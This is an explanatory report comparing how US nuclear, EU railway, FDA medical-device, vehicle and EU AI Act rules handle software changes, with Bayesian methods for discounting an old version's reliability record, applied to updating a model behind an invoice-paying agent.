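Nuclear operators and railways, like aircraft manufacturers, change their equipment too often for a regulator to approve every change in advance. Nuclear rules in the United States and railway rules in the European Union both leave the first decision to the company that wants the change. A US nuclear operator may make a change without prior approval if it stays within the limits of the plant's safety analysis. An EU railway judges how significant a change is, partly by how new it is and whether the railway could undo it.

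### The US nuclear rule

Every US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it might suffer and the calculations showing that it would withstand them. Under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule called 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may change what the report describes without prior approval, unless the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. According to the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator must first obtain a licence amendment if the change would:

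1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report doesn't cover;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover;
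7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from the calculation methods behind the safety analysis.

Meeting one criterion is enough, even if the change makes the plant safer in other ways. The NRC's guidance on digital upgrades (2018) lets operators weigh a change's good and bad effects together only if those effects depend on each other. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a new model's better reading of credit notes could not offset a new tendency to pay invoices twice.

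The criterion on methods prevents a different mistake, which is analysing the old design with one method and the new design with another. The results may then differ because of the methods. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, agency staff advised in 1997 that operators should use the same valid method to analyse the plant before and after the change. The invoice company would make this mistake if it compared the old agent's record, which counts errors that suppliers reported, with a trial of the new model in which an accountant checked every payment.

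An operator that decides it needs no approval must write down why and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Before applying the criteria, the operator must do its own engineering work to establish that the change is safe, because meeting none of the criteria doesn't prove that it is.

### Why software was hard to fit

Nuclear plants install several copies of important equipment in case some fail. Suppose a reactor has four channels of sensors and electronics, and shuts down when any two of them detect a problem. The system fails only if at least three channels fail. If each channel fails independently on 1 demand in 1,000, this happens about 4 times in a billion demands.

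Now suppose that all four channels run the same program, and that 1% of a channel's failures come from a software fault that disables all four at once. The system then fails about once in 100,000 demands, or 2,500 times as often. Engineers call such a shared failure a common-cause failure. An early guideline from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) listed it among the main issues with computers in safety systems.

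The invoice company could have the same problem. If a second agent checks the first one's payments and both run on the same model, a single update changes both. If the new model misreads a type of credit note, both agents may then make the same mistake.

Common-cause failures made the eight criteria hard to apply. Nobody had a convincing way to calculate the probability of a hidden software fault, so an operator couldn't easily show that a digital upgrade made malfunctions only minimally more likely. If the safety analysis assumed that one channel might fail, the loss of all four channels could also count as a malfunction with a new result. On a strict reading of the criteria, almost any digital replacement for duplicated equipment might have needed a licence amendment.

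EPRI's *Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (2002) was meant to help operators with such cases, including updates to equipment that was already digital. The NRC endorsed it, but its inspectors later found that operators performed and documented their evaluations inconsistently.

### The 2018 and 2020 guidance

The NRC responded in May 2018 with Supplement 1 to its Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22. The supplement took more than three years of work and 50 public meetings, according to *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems* by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association.

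The supplement explains how an operator can use a written, qualitative argument in place of a calculated probability. The operator must show that the likelihood of failure is "sufficiently low", meaning that failure is much less likely than the single failures in the safety analysis and about as likely as other shared failures that the analysis leaves out, such as calibration errors. If the operator can show this for a software fault, it doesn't have to consider the fault's effects. Otherwise it must work out those effects, and may still be able to proceed if the safety analysis already covers them.

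The argument draws on three kinds of evidence: the design, the quality of the development process, and operating experience. Design and process are always essential, though good operating experience can usually compensate for weaknesses in them. If a device is simple, thorough testing can compensate for a lack of operating experience.

The NRC counts a good operating record as evidence only if the equipment with that record has a substantially similar architecture and has worked in similar conditions and modes of operation. The operator should also find out which protective features that equipment had. The Therac-20's record would have failed this last check as evidence for the Therac-25, because the Therac-25 lacked the older machine's interlocks.

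Under these conditions, the 4,600 invoices would be weak evidence of a new model's reliability. The company can't show that the old and new models are similar internally. Other customers may have used the new model millions of times, but the company can't see how often it failed, and few of those customers used it to pay invoices.

The supplement lists changes that operators can probably make without approval, such as replacing analogue relays with digital ones or installing digital controls for chillers. Upgrades need more careful review if they connect separate channels or combine functions that used to run on separate equipment, such as a new control panel that also links two independent systems.

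The industry then incorporated the supplement into its own guidance. NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), known as Appendix D of NEI 96-07, replaced the parts of the 2002 guideline on 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC endorsed Appendix D "with additions" in *RG 1.187, Rev. 2* and issued a further clarification in *Guidance for Implementation of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021).

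### Proposed changes in 2026

In July 2026, the NRC proposed to amend the rule. Operators could use a numerical risk model to show that a change increases the likelihood of accidents and malfunctions no more than minimally. The model would estimate the frequency of reactor core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material. It would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must already have accepted it for an earlier application. The operator would also have to preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of protection. The other six criteria would still apply, though a second amendment would let operators change some calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their process for validating those methods.

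A risk model may work well for a new pump because operators have long records of how often pumps fail. For new software, someone still has to estimate the chance that a hidden fault disables every channel, which operators didn't know to begin with.

The public had until 31 August to comment on the proposal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). It seems to have still been pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

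The NRC is revising its digital guidance too. The 2018 supplement was not aimed at replacements of the reactor protection system or the system that starts emergency safety equipment, and NRC staff repeated this when answering comments on later guidance. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that a November draft removes wording that seemed to rule out such replacements without approval. The NRC now says this wording "gave a mistaken impression". Under the draft, the eight criteria would still apply to these systems, which include some of the most important software in the plant, but operators could apply the criteria themselves. The draft is open for comment for 30 days from 20 November.

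### The European railway rule

Regulation 402/2013 sets out a common method for assessing risk when a European railway changes its equipment, operations or organisation. The company proposing the change first decides whether it affects safety. If it does, and national law has no rule of its own for deciding which changes are significant, the company considers six criteria:

- **Consequence of failure:** the worst credible outcome, allowing for safety barriers outside the changed system.
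- **Novelty:** how new the change is to the railway industry, and how new it is to this company.
- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the company can observe the changed system throughout its life and intervene.
- **Reversibility:** whether the company can go back to the old system.
- **Additionality:** the combined effect of this change and other recent safety-related changes that the company judged not significant.

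The regulation gives no scores or weights. The company relies on expert judgement and must document its decision. If it decides the change is not significant, it manages the risks under its own safety management system.

For a significant change, the company must define the system, identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can do this in three ways:

1. It can follow a recognised code of practice that controls the hazard.
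2. It can compare the system with a similar one, called a reference system, that has proved acceptably safe in use.
3. It can estimate the risk explicitly. Under a 2015 amendment, a technical failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths should occur no more than once in a billion operating hours.

An independent assessment body then examines how the company applied the method and what results the company got. The body may be part of the same company if it is sufficiently independent of the people making the change. The company remains responsible for the final decision and may disagree with the body's report, but it must justify and document any disagreement.

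Comparison with a reference system is the closest of these methods to reusing a predecessor's record. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces, operate in similar conditions, and still qualify for approval today. If the new system differs from it, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe. The old system's record, like the 4,600 payments, therefore sets the standard the new system must meet, and the company needs other evidence that the new system meets it.

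### Modified software and equivalent safety

Railway software also has to meet technical standards. EN 50716:2023 replaced two earlier European standards, one for signalling software and one for software on trains. When developers modify a program, they must analyse how the change affects the rest of the software and the wider system. They then return to the earliest development stage the change affects and repeat the work from there. A coding error may take them back only to coding, while a new requirement takes them back to the specification. They also rerun tests to check that functions they didn't mean to change still work. These steps must be more rigorous when safety relies more on the software.

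French law adds a principle called *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME), or "globally at least equivalent". Decree 2017-440 applies it to metros, trams and similar systems. A new or substantially modified system must be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and other people as comparable existing systems.

The word "globally" means that some risks can rise if others fall. Suppose a new train control system prevents four accidents a decade that would have happened under the old one, but causes one of a new kind. If the accidents are equally severe, the new system could satisfy the French principle. Under the US nuclear rule, a comparable change would need approval, because it creates a type of accident that the safety analysis doesn't cover.

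Model updates often involve the same trade-off. In the earlier example, the updated version corrected 70 mistakes and made 40 new ones. It would pass a test of overall equivalence if all mistakes were equally serious, but the 40 new ones could still occur in work the company no longer checks.

### One software update under both rules

Suppose a manufacturer releases version 4 of the software for an industrial controller. A nuclear plant uses two of these controllers to run two chillers, which cool rooms containing safety equipment. A railway uses the same controller to lower the barriers at a level crossing. The plant and the railway both run version 3.

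The nuclear operator would go through these steps:

1. It checks whether the update affects a function in the safety analysis report. It does, because the report relies on the chillers. Suppose that the technical specifications don't need to change.
2. It compares how the two versions can fail. Version 3 stops the chiller if it loses a sensor signal, while version 4 keeps running on the last reading.
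3. It considers whether one fault in version 4 could stop both chillers, perhaps because both controllers mishandle the same date.
4. It gathers evidence about the design, the development process and experience with version 4 elsewhere. Version 3's record helps only if the versions are similar enough.
5. If the likelihood of failure is sufficiently low and the update meets none of the other criteria, the operator installs it, keeps a written evaluation and includes the change in its next report to the NRC.
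6. If not, it checks whether the safety analysis already covers the loss of both chillers. If the analysis doesn't, the operator can ask for a licence amendment or change its plan, for example by keeping version 3 on one chiller.

If version 4 also let the two controllers share data over a network, the operator would have to check that they remained independent. Under the industry's guidance, a change that reduces independence needs prior approval.

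The railway would start with the worst credible outcome, which is a train hitting a car because the barriers stayed up. A separate signal that stops trains until the barriers are down would make such a collision less likely. The railway knows the controller well, so the update isn't very novel. It can monitor the barriers remotely and reinstall version 3 within an hour. On these facts, it might reasonably judge the update not significant.

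But suppose the railway had also replaced the crossing's sensors and changed its warning time in the past year, and had judged both changes not significant. Under additionality, the railway must consider all three changes together, and the combined change might need the full assessment. The answer could also change if version 4 converted the stored settings to a format that version 3 can't read, because the railway could no longer easily go back to version 3.

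### What decides the outcome

| | US nuclear rule | European railway rule |
|---|---|---|
| Possible consequences | Central to most of the criteria | The worst credible case is a criterion |
| Novelty | Matters if it could cause a new type of accident or malfunction | A criterion, even if the change is new only to the company |
| Monitoring and reversibility | Not among the eight criteria | Two of the six criteria |
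| Earlier small changes | Become part of the report that later changes are compared with | Count together if the company judged them not significant |
| Number of lines changed | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
| Outside review, if required | The NRC, before the change | An independent assessment body |

As in aviation, a company can't treat a change as harmless just because it is short, although the number of lines changed can affect its complexity.

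Because the nuclear rule's baseline moves, increases in risk can accumulate over successive changes, as they can when developers compare each version of an agent only with the one before. The eight criteria don't explicitly require the operator to add up past increases, although the limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material still apply.

Reversibility is especially useful for judging model updates, but the criterion in Regulation 402/2013 covers only going back to the old system. The invoice company can return to the old model until the provider retires it, but may not be able to recover money that the new model has already sent to the wrong account. A company borrowing the criterion should therefore also ask how quickly it would notice a mistake and whether it could reverse the payment.

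### Companies that classify their own changes

A company usually wants its change to fall into the easier category, because a nuclear operator then avoids a licence amendment and a railway avoids the independent assessment. The people who classify the change may also be the ones who planned it and have a deadline to meet.

Experience in the United States suggests this is a real problem. The NRC wrote the current version of 10 CFR 50.59 in 1999 because operators had applied the earlier criteria inconsistently, and its inspectors again found inconsistency in the digital evaluations that led to the 2018 guidance. Operators need to report only every 24 months, so a wrong decision may be in effect long before the NRC reads about it.

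The best-known dispute over the rule concerned the San Onofre nuclear plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators without seeking a licence amendment for the new design as a whole. In January 2012, a tube in one of them leaked after less than a year of operation, and inspections found unexpected wear in many other tubes. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that the agency's inspectors had missed an opportunity to question Edison's evaluation. Even a full licence review might not have prevented the failure, because the manufacturer's computer code had underestimated the speed of the steam around the tubes and reviewers might have accepted its results.

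Letting operators decide makes sense because they know their equipment better than a regulator does, and because a long approval process can delay the switch to safer equipment. The NRC notes that digital systems can continuously check themselves for faults, which many analogue ones can't. Both rules also require written reasons, so an inspector can later challenge a decision.

An invoice company that updates its model usually has no inspector. The manager who wants the cheaper or faster model may also decide that the update is minor, and nobody else may review that decision. The company could borrow the railways' approach by having its internal auditors, or someone else with no stake in the update, read the written reasons for the decision before the new model makes any payments.

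## Can changes be approved before they are made?

Nuclear operators and railways assess each change when they want to make it. A regulator can also approve a specified range of changes in advance, along with the tests that each one must pass. The manufacturer may then make any change within that range without a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this approach in detail for medical devices that use AI.

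The FDA normally reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires another submission. This process suits a metal implant better than a program whose maker retrains it on new scans. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device. Changes made according to the plan need no further submission.

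### What a plan contains

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which reissues guidance from December 2024. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. A plan has three parts.

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends including only a few, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every device will get the same ones. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes some of the agency's examples. The manufacturer of a skin-lesion tool could use a plan to support more smartphones whose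 cameras meet a minimum standard, but not to add thermal imaging or to offer the tool directly to patients. The manufacturer of a patient monitor could use one to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, but not to make a new kind of prediction.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out each change. It covers four subjects:

1. Data: how the manufacturer will collect new cases, establish the right answers, and keep the test cases away from the people and programs that train the model.
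2. Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining.
3. Performance: the study design, the statistical tests and the results the new version must achieve.
4. Release: how the manufacturer will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

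Under its testing rules, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as the last modified version, which makes a slow decline over several updates easier to see. Manufacturers must also check that the update hasn't damaged performance it was not meant to change, as negative flips do.

If a new version misses its targets, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the specifics of the plan. Without this restriction, a manufacturer could keep testing until a version passed by chance. A version with a 20% chance of passing each test would have a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

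A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

### One device and its second version

Fibresolve, which the FDA authorised in 2024, is a program that examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung disease that is hard to distinguish from about 200 others. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, updated the program under a PCCP. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA.

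Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the lungs can expel). Version 2 combines the two networks' results. If the extra information is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

The plan required version 2 to meet the targets set for the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the program identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the program correctly rules out. The plan also required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

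| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified, of 83 patients with IPF | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Ruled out, of 217 patients without IPF | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Correct, of all 300 | 222 | 228 |

Version 2 passed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the data ruled out a 10-point loss but did not show an improvement.

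The two versions disagreed on 10 patients. Since version 2 was right about six more patients overall, it must have corrected eight mistakes and made two new ones. Those two were 0.9% of the patients version 1 had gotten right, a far smaller share than for the language models in Sheng and Lu's comparisons. The design probably helped, because version 2 still contains version 1 and relied on it entirely for the 29 patients whose lung measurement was missing.

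This is a good test of a narrow change, but the standard was lenient. It allowed a real loss of almost 10 points, which would mean missing about a quarter of the cases that version 1 found. For an invoice agent, the same margin would allow almost 1 payment in 10 to go wrong. The 300 patients were also the same ones used in the original validation study, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not a new external validation. If a manufacturer judged every future version on these patients, it could choose versions that happened to work well for them but not for others.

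### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of the devices, or 5.4%, had a plan. Public documents described all the recommended elements for 72% of the plans.

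Change control plans are becoming more common in radiology, which accounts for most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, including 22 that the FDA cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining, so a hospital could know that its device was allowed to change but not what would prompt a change.

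### Have generative models been admitted?

The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a large language model. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025 for a narrow task under a clinician's supervision. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical action. Approving future changes to the language model in advance would be a bigger step, and the FDA is still asking how to handle such changes.

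In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The FDA says the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the paper recognises that a generative device can change through its prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and orchestration software as well as its model. An agent's configuration has much the same components.

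One idea in the paper is to use the tests a device passed before approval as a baseline and repeat them after a modification. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could set out that process. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

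Some of the monitoring might depend on language models. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA has set no validation thresholds for language models that judge other models' answers. If a manufacturer uses such a judge to choose an update, the paper recommends an independent clinical evaluation of the update as well. Otherwise, a change in the judge could be mistaken for an improvement in the device.

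### The process for updating a vehicle

Under UN Regulation 156, which the European Union has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's process for making software updates and doesn't need a list of planned updates. A manufacturer that passes gets a certificate for its software update management system, valid for up to three years.

To pass, the manufacturer must show that it can identify the software on each vehicle, work out which other systems an update might affect, and check that the update is compatible with the vehicles receiving it. It must also determine whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the authority's approval of the design. If an over-the-air update fails partway through, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

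The regulation links software to approvals through an identifier called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R79SWIN refers to software relevant to Regulation 79, on steering. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions under each identifier, with data for checking that nobody has altered them.

If a manufacturer changes the music player without affecting steering, R79SWIN stays the same. If it changes how the car keeps to its lane, it must assess whether the steering approval still covers the result. When the change requires an extension of that approval or a new one, the manufacturer must notify the authority, obtain the approval and give the software a new R79SWIN. It must also report changes to the update process that could affect its certificate.

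The RXSWIN resembles the configuration fingerprint described earlier, but it tracks legal approvals and doesn't have to change with every edit. The audit doesn't estimate how often the updated car will fail, and an aircraft program's software level doesn't provide a failure rate either. Evidence about braking or steering has to come from tests under the regulations for those systems.

### Counting miles across software releases

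The United States does not apply Regulation 156, and self-driving companies there update their cars' software often. Their published reliability records are among the largest for any AI system and span many software versions.

A single software version rarely covers enough miles to provide evidence about deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a figure that follows from the rule of three. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and no company would leave its software unchanged for that long.

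Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, therefore pools its miles. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, studied 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Waymo's public figures to June 2025 cover 96 million miles and show 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and 80% fewer involving any injury.

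These figures describe what the fleet did over the whole period. Using them to predict the next million miles requires assuming that the current software is at least about as safe as the average of the versions that produced them. Critics can reasonably object that each update weakens the link to the earlier miles. The oldest miles may come from software that shares little with today's, and a serious fault in the newest release would barely affect the total.

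One reply is that a large fleet can quickly build a new record for common events. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives a new release every six weeks, so that each release covers 12 million miles. The table uses round numbers for human drivers on the same roads, except that the death rate is Kalra and Paddock's:

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Expected from humans in 12 million miles | Chance of none at the human rate |
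|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 4 | 48 | Practically zero |
| Crash with serious injury | 0.2 | 2.4 | 9% |
| Death | 0.0109 | 0.13 | 88% |

If the new release had only 10 injury crashes, the company would have strong evidence that its injury crash rate was lower than that of human drivers, even without counting miles driven by older versions. Six weeks without a serious injury would be suggestive, and six weeks without a death would show almost nothing. So the old record matters most for rare, severe outcomes, which are also where it is hardest to check that the old and new versions are alike.

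Self-driving companies also test new software before releasing it widely. Waymo has described doing this in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. It can replay situations that earlier versions met and look for new mistakes. The pooled record is then partly evidence about this process, since many releases went through it and the overall crash rate stayed low. That is a good reason to expect another routine release to be safe, but a weaker reason to expect the same of a redesign of the whole driving system, because the earlier routine releases didn't test such a redesign.

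Driving software can also have a specific fault despite a low crash rate. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported that violations continued after Waymo updated the software to prevent them. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous, but Waymo reported no injuries from these incidents, so they would not have affected the injury figures.

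California mainly controls where and how the cars may drive. Under deployment rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018 and proposed to revise in 2025, a permit covers stated operating conditions, such as areas, types of road and speeds. A company needs approval to go beyond those conditions, but an ordinary software release that stays within them doesn't require a new permit. The invoice company would follow the same policy if it required approval to raise the payment limit but let its staff change the model without it.

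### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Before putting a high-risk AI system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. An agent that only pays supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk.

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

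Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. For other systems, planned updates can also fall outside the definition of a substantial modification, which covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan.

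Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If its original assessment covered monthly retraining on new applications, with limits on how far accuracy may fall for any group of applicants, an update within those limits wouldn't require another assessment. If the company made an unplanned switch to another maker's model, it would have to determine whether the switch affected compliance. Under Article 25, a customer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

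These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe its planned changes, and considers the FDA's plans the most developed model to follow. A provider might write "we will replace the model with better versions" and argue that this covers every later change. If that argument were accepted, the rule would have little effect, because the assessor would have no particular change to examine.

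The EU may soon have a closer equivalent of the FDA's system. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add predetermined change control plans to European device law. The plans' main weakness, according to the paper, is that manufacturers can include only changes they anticipate when they apply, and makers of innovative AI often can't predict what they will need to change.

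### When another company controls the model

IMVARIA could write a useful plan because it chose the new inputs, trained the added network and decided when to release the result. A business that rents a language model controls none of this, so it can't properly describe the modification or set rules for retraining.

The FDA raises this problem in its discussion paper, where it asks about changes made by the developer of an underlying model. It also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer would give the agency information about the model. According to Innolitics, the file could include the developer's commitments to notify device makers of updates. Filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Developers may see little reason to disclose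 so much, and the FDA asks what would make the file useful.

A business in this position can still prepare part of a plan. The invoice company could decide now which old invoices it will use to test a new model, which mistakes will rule that model out, and who will approve payments until the results are in. It could also put in writing that any change to the payment limit needs separate approval. Deciding this early makes it harder for a manager to relax the standard just because the new model is cheaper or the old one is about to be withdrawn.

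But such a plan can't justify the light testing that a narrow change allows. IMVARIA's team knew that version 2 added three pieces of patient information and one network, so it could focus on whether diagnosis had got worse. The invoice company has no such description of what changed in a new model, so it still has to test the model as a whole.

The invoice company also has a weaker fallback than IMVARIA. IMVARIA can keep version 1 for as long as it likes, but the invoice company loses its old model when the provider retires it, so it should try to negotiate a longer notice period in its contract.

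## How can the old version's record be counted at a discount?

Suppose the invoice company has tried the new model on 300 invoices, and the model paid all of them correctly. The company also wants to give some weight to the old model's 4,600 correct payments. Statisticians who run clinical trials have the same problem when they want to use results from earlier trials, and they have developed several ways to discount old data.

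### Updating a belief about the failure rate

Bayesian methods express uncertainty about the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as a probability distribution. The prior distribution describes what an assessor believes before seeing the data, and the posterior distribution describes what the assessor should believe afterwards. When each task either succeeds or fails, the most convenient choice is a beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and the relative plausibility of a pfd of p is

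p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

To update a beta distribution, the assessor adds the number of failures to a and the number of successes to b. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, calls a and b "pseudo-counts" because the prior has the same effect as that many earlier observations. The sum of a and b is the prior's effective sample size.

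Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 300 clean payments it becomes Beta(1, 301). Whenever a is 1, the probability that the pfd exceeds some value x is (1 − x)^b. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/b), or about 3/b.

With b = 301, the Bayesian bound is 0.0099, or about 1 in 100. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the pfd is below this bound. The rule of three gives almost the same number, but its meaning is less direct.

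### The power prior

Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. The likelihood is the probability of the observed record for a given pfd. If w is the chosen power, or weight, the rule is

prior for the new version ∝ (likelihood of the old record)^w × initial prior,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A weight of 0 ignores the old record, and a weight of 1 treats old and new payments as equally informative.

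For the invoice agent, the likelihood of the old record is (1 − p)^4600. Raising it to the power of the weight w gives (1 − p)^(4600w), which is the likelihood of 4,600w clean payments. The company therefore multiplies the old count by w and adds the result to the new count. If the old record had contained failures, the company would multiply those by w too.

Starting from a uniform prior, b is 1 + 4,600w + 300:

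| Weight on old record | Old payments counted | b | 95% upper bound on pfd | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 301 | 0.0099 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1 | 460 | 761 | 0.0039 | 1 in 250 |
| 0.25 | 1,150 | 1,451 | 0.0021 | 1 in 480 |
| 0.5 | 2,300 | 2,601 | 0.0012 | 1 in 870 |
| 1 | 4,600 | 4,901 | 0.0006 | 1 in 1,600 |

Even at a quarter weight, the old model supplies 1,150 of the 1,450 payments counted, or 79% of the evidence. At full weight it supplies 94%. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) warns drug companies about the same imbalance. If a company tests a drug in children and adds the adult results without a discount, the adult data will often overwhelm the children's data, whatever the children's trial finds.

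The power prior also gives the old record the same weight when the new results contradict it. Suppose three of the 300 payments had been wrong. At a quarter weight, the posterior would be Beta(4, 1448), with an average pfd of 4/1,452, or about 1 in 360, even though the new model had just failed on 1 in 100 payments. The FDA calls this static discounting, and contrasts it with dynamic methods, which borrow less from the old data when the new data differ. Dynamic methods protect better against such conflicts, but the assessor has to choose more settings.

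### The hierarchical model

A hierarchical model treats the versions as members of one family. Each has its own pfd, and the model learns from past versions how much members of the family tend to differ. One way to write it is

log(p₁), log(p₂), …, log(p_new) ~ Normal(μ, τ²),

where μ is the family's average on a logarithmic scale and τ measures the spread between versions. The assessor also needs prior distributions for μ and τ. If τ is zero, all versions are equally reliable and the old record counts in full. If τ is large, it counts for very little.

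Suppose the company knew the old version's pfd exactly but knew nothing else about μ. The 95% upper bound on the new version's pfd would then be the old pfd multiplied by exp(1.645 × √2 × τ). If the spread τ is 0.5, meaning a typical version differs from the family average by a factor of about 1.6, the bound is about 3 times the old pfd. If τ is 1, the bound is about 10 times the old pfd.

*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from medicine. Researchers planning a trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, had placebo results for 513 patients from eight earlier trials. The share of patients who improved on placebo ranged from 12% to 37%. Because the trials differed so much, the researchers used a Beta(11, 32) prior, which is worth only 43 patients, about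 8% of the original number. The new trial then compared 24 patients on the drug with just 6 on placebo.

The company can't estimate τ from one old version, because measuring the differences between versions takes more than one. Weber and colleagues warn that the choice of prior for τ is crucial when there are fewer than five past sources. In Sheng and Lu's comparison of open models, the longest model line had only three versions.

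There is a mathematical connection between the spread and the power prior's weight. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, show how to get a guide value for the weight from a hierarchical model. In the simplest case, with normally distributed measurements and one old dataset of size n, the two methods agree if

w = 1 / (1 + n/m), where m = σ²/(2τ²)

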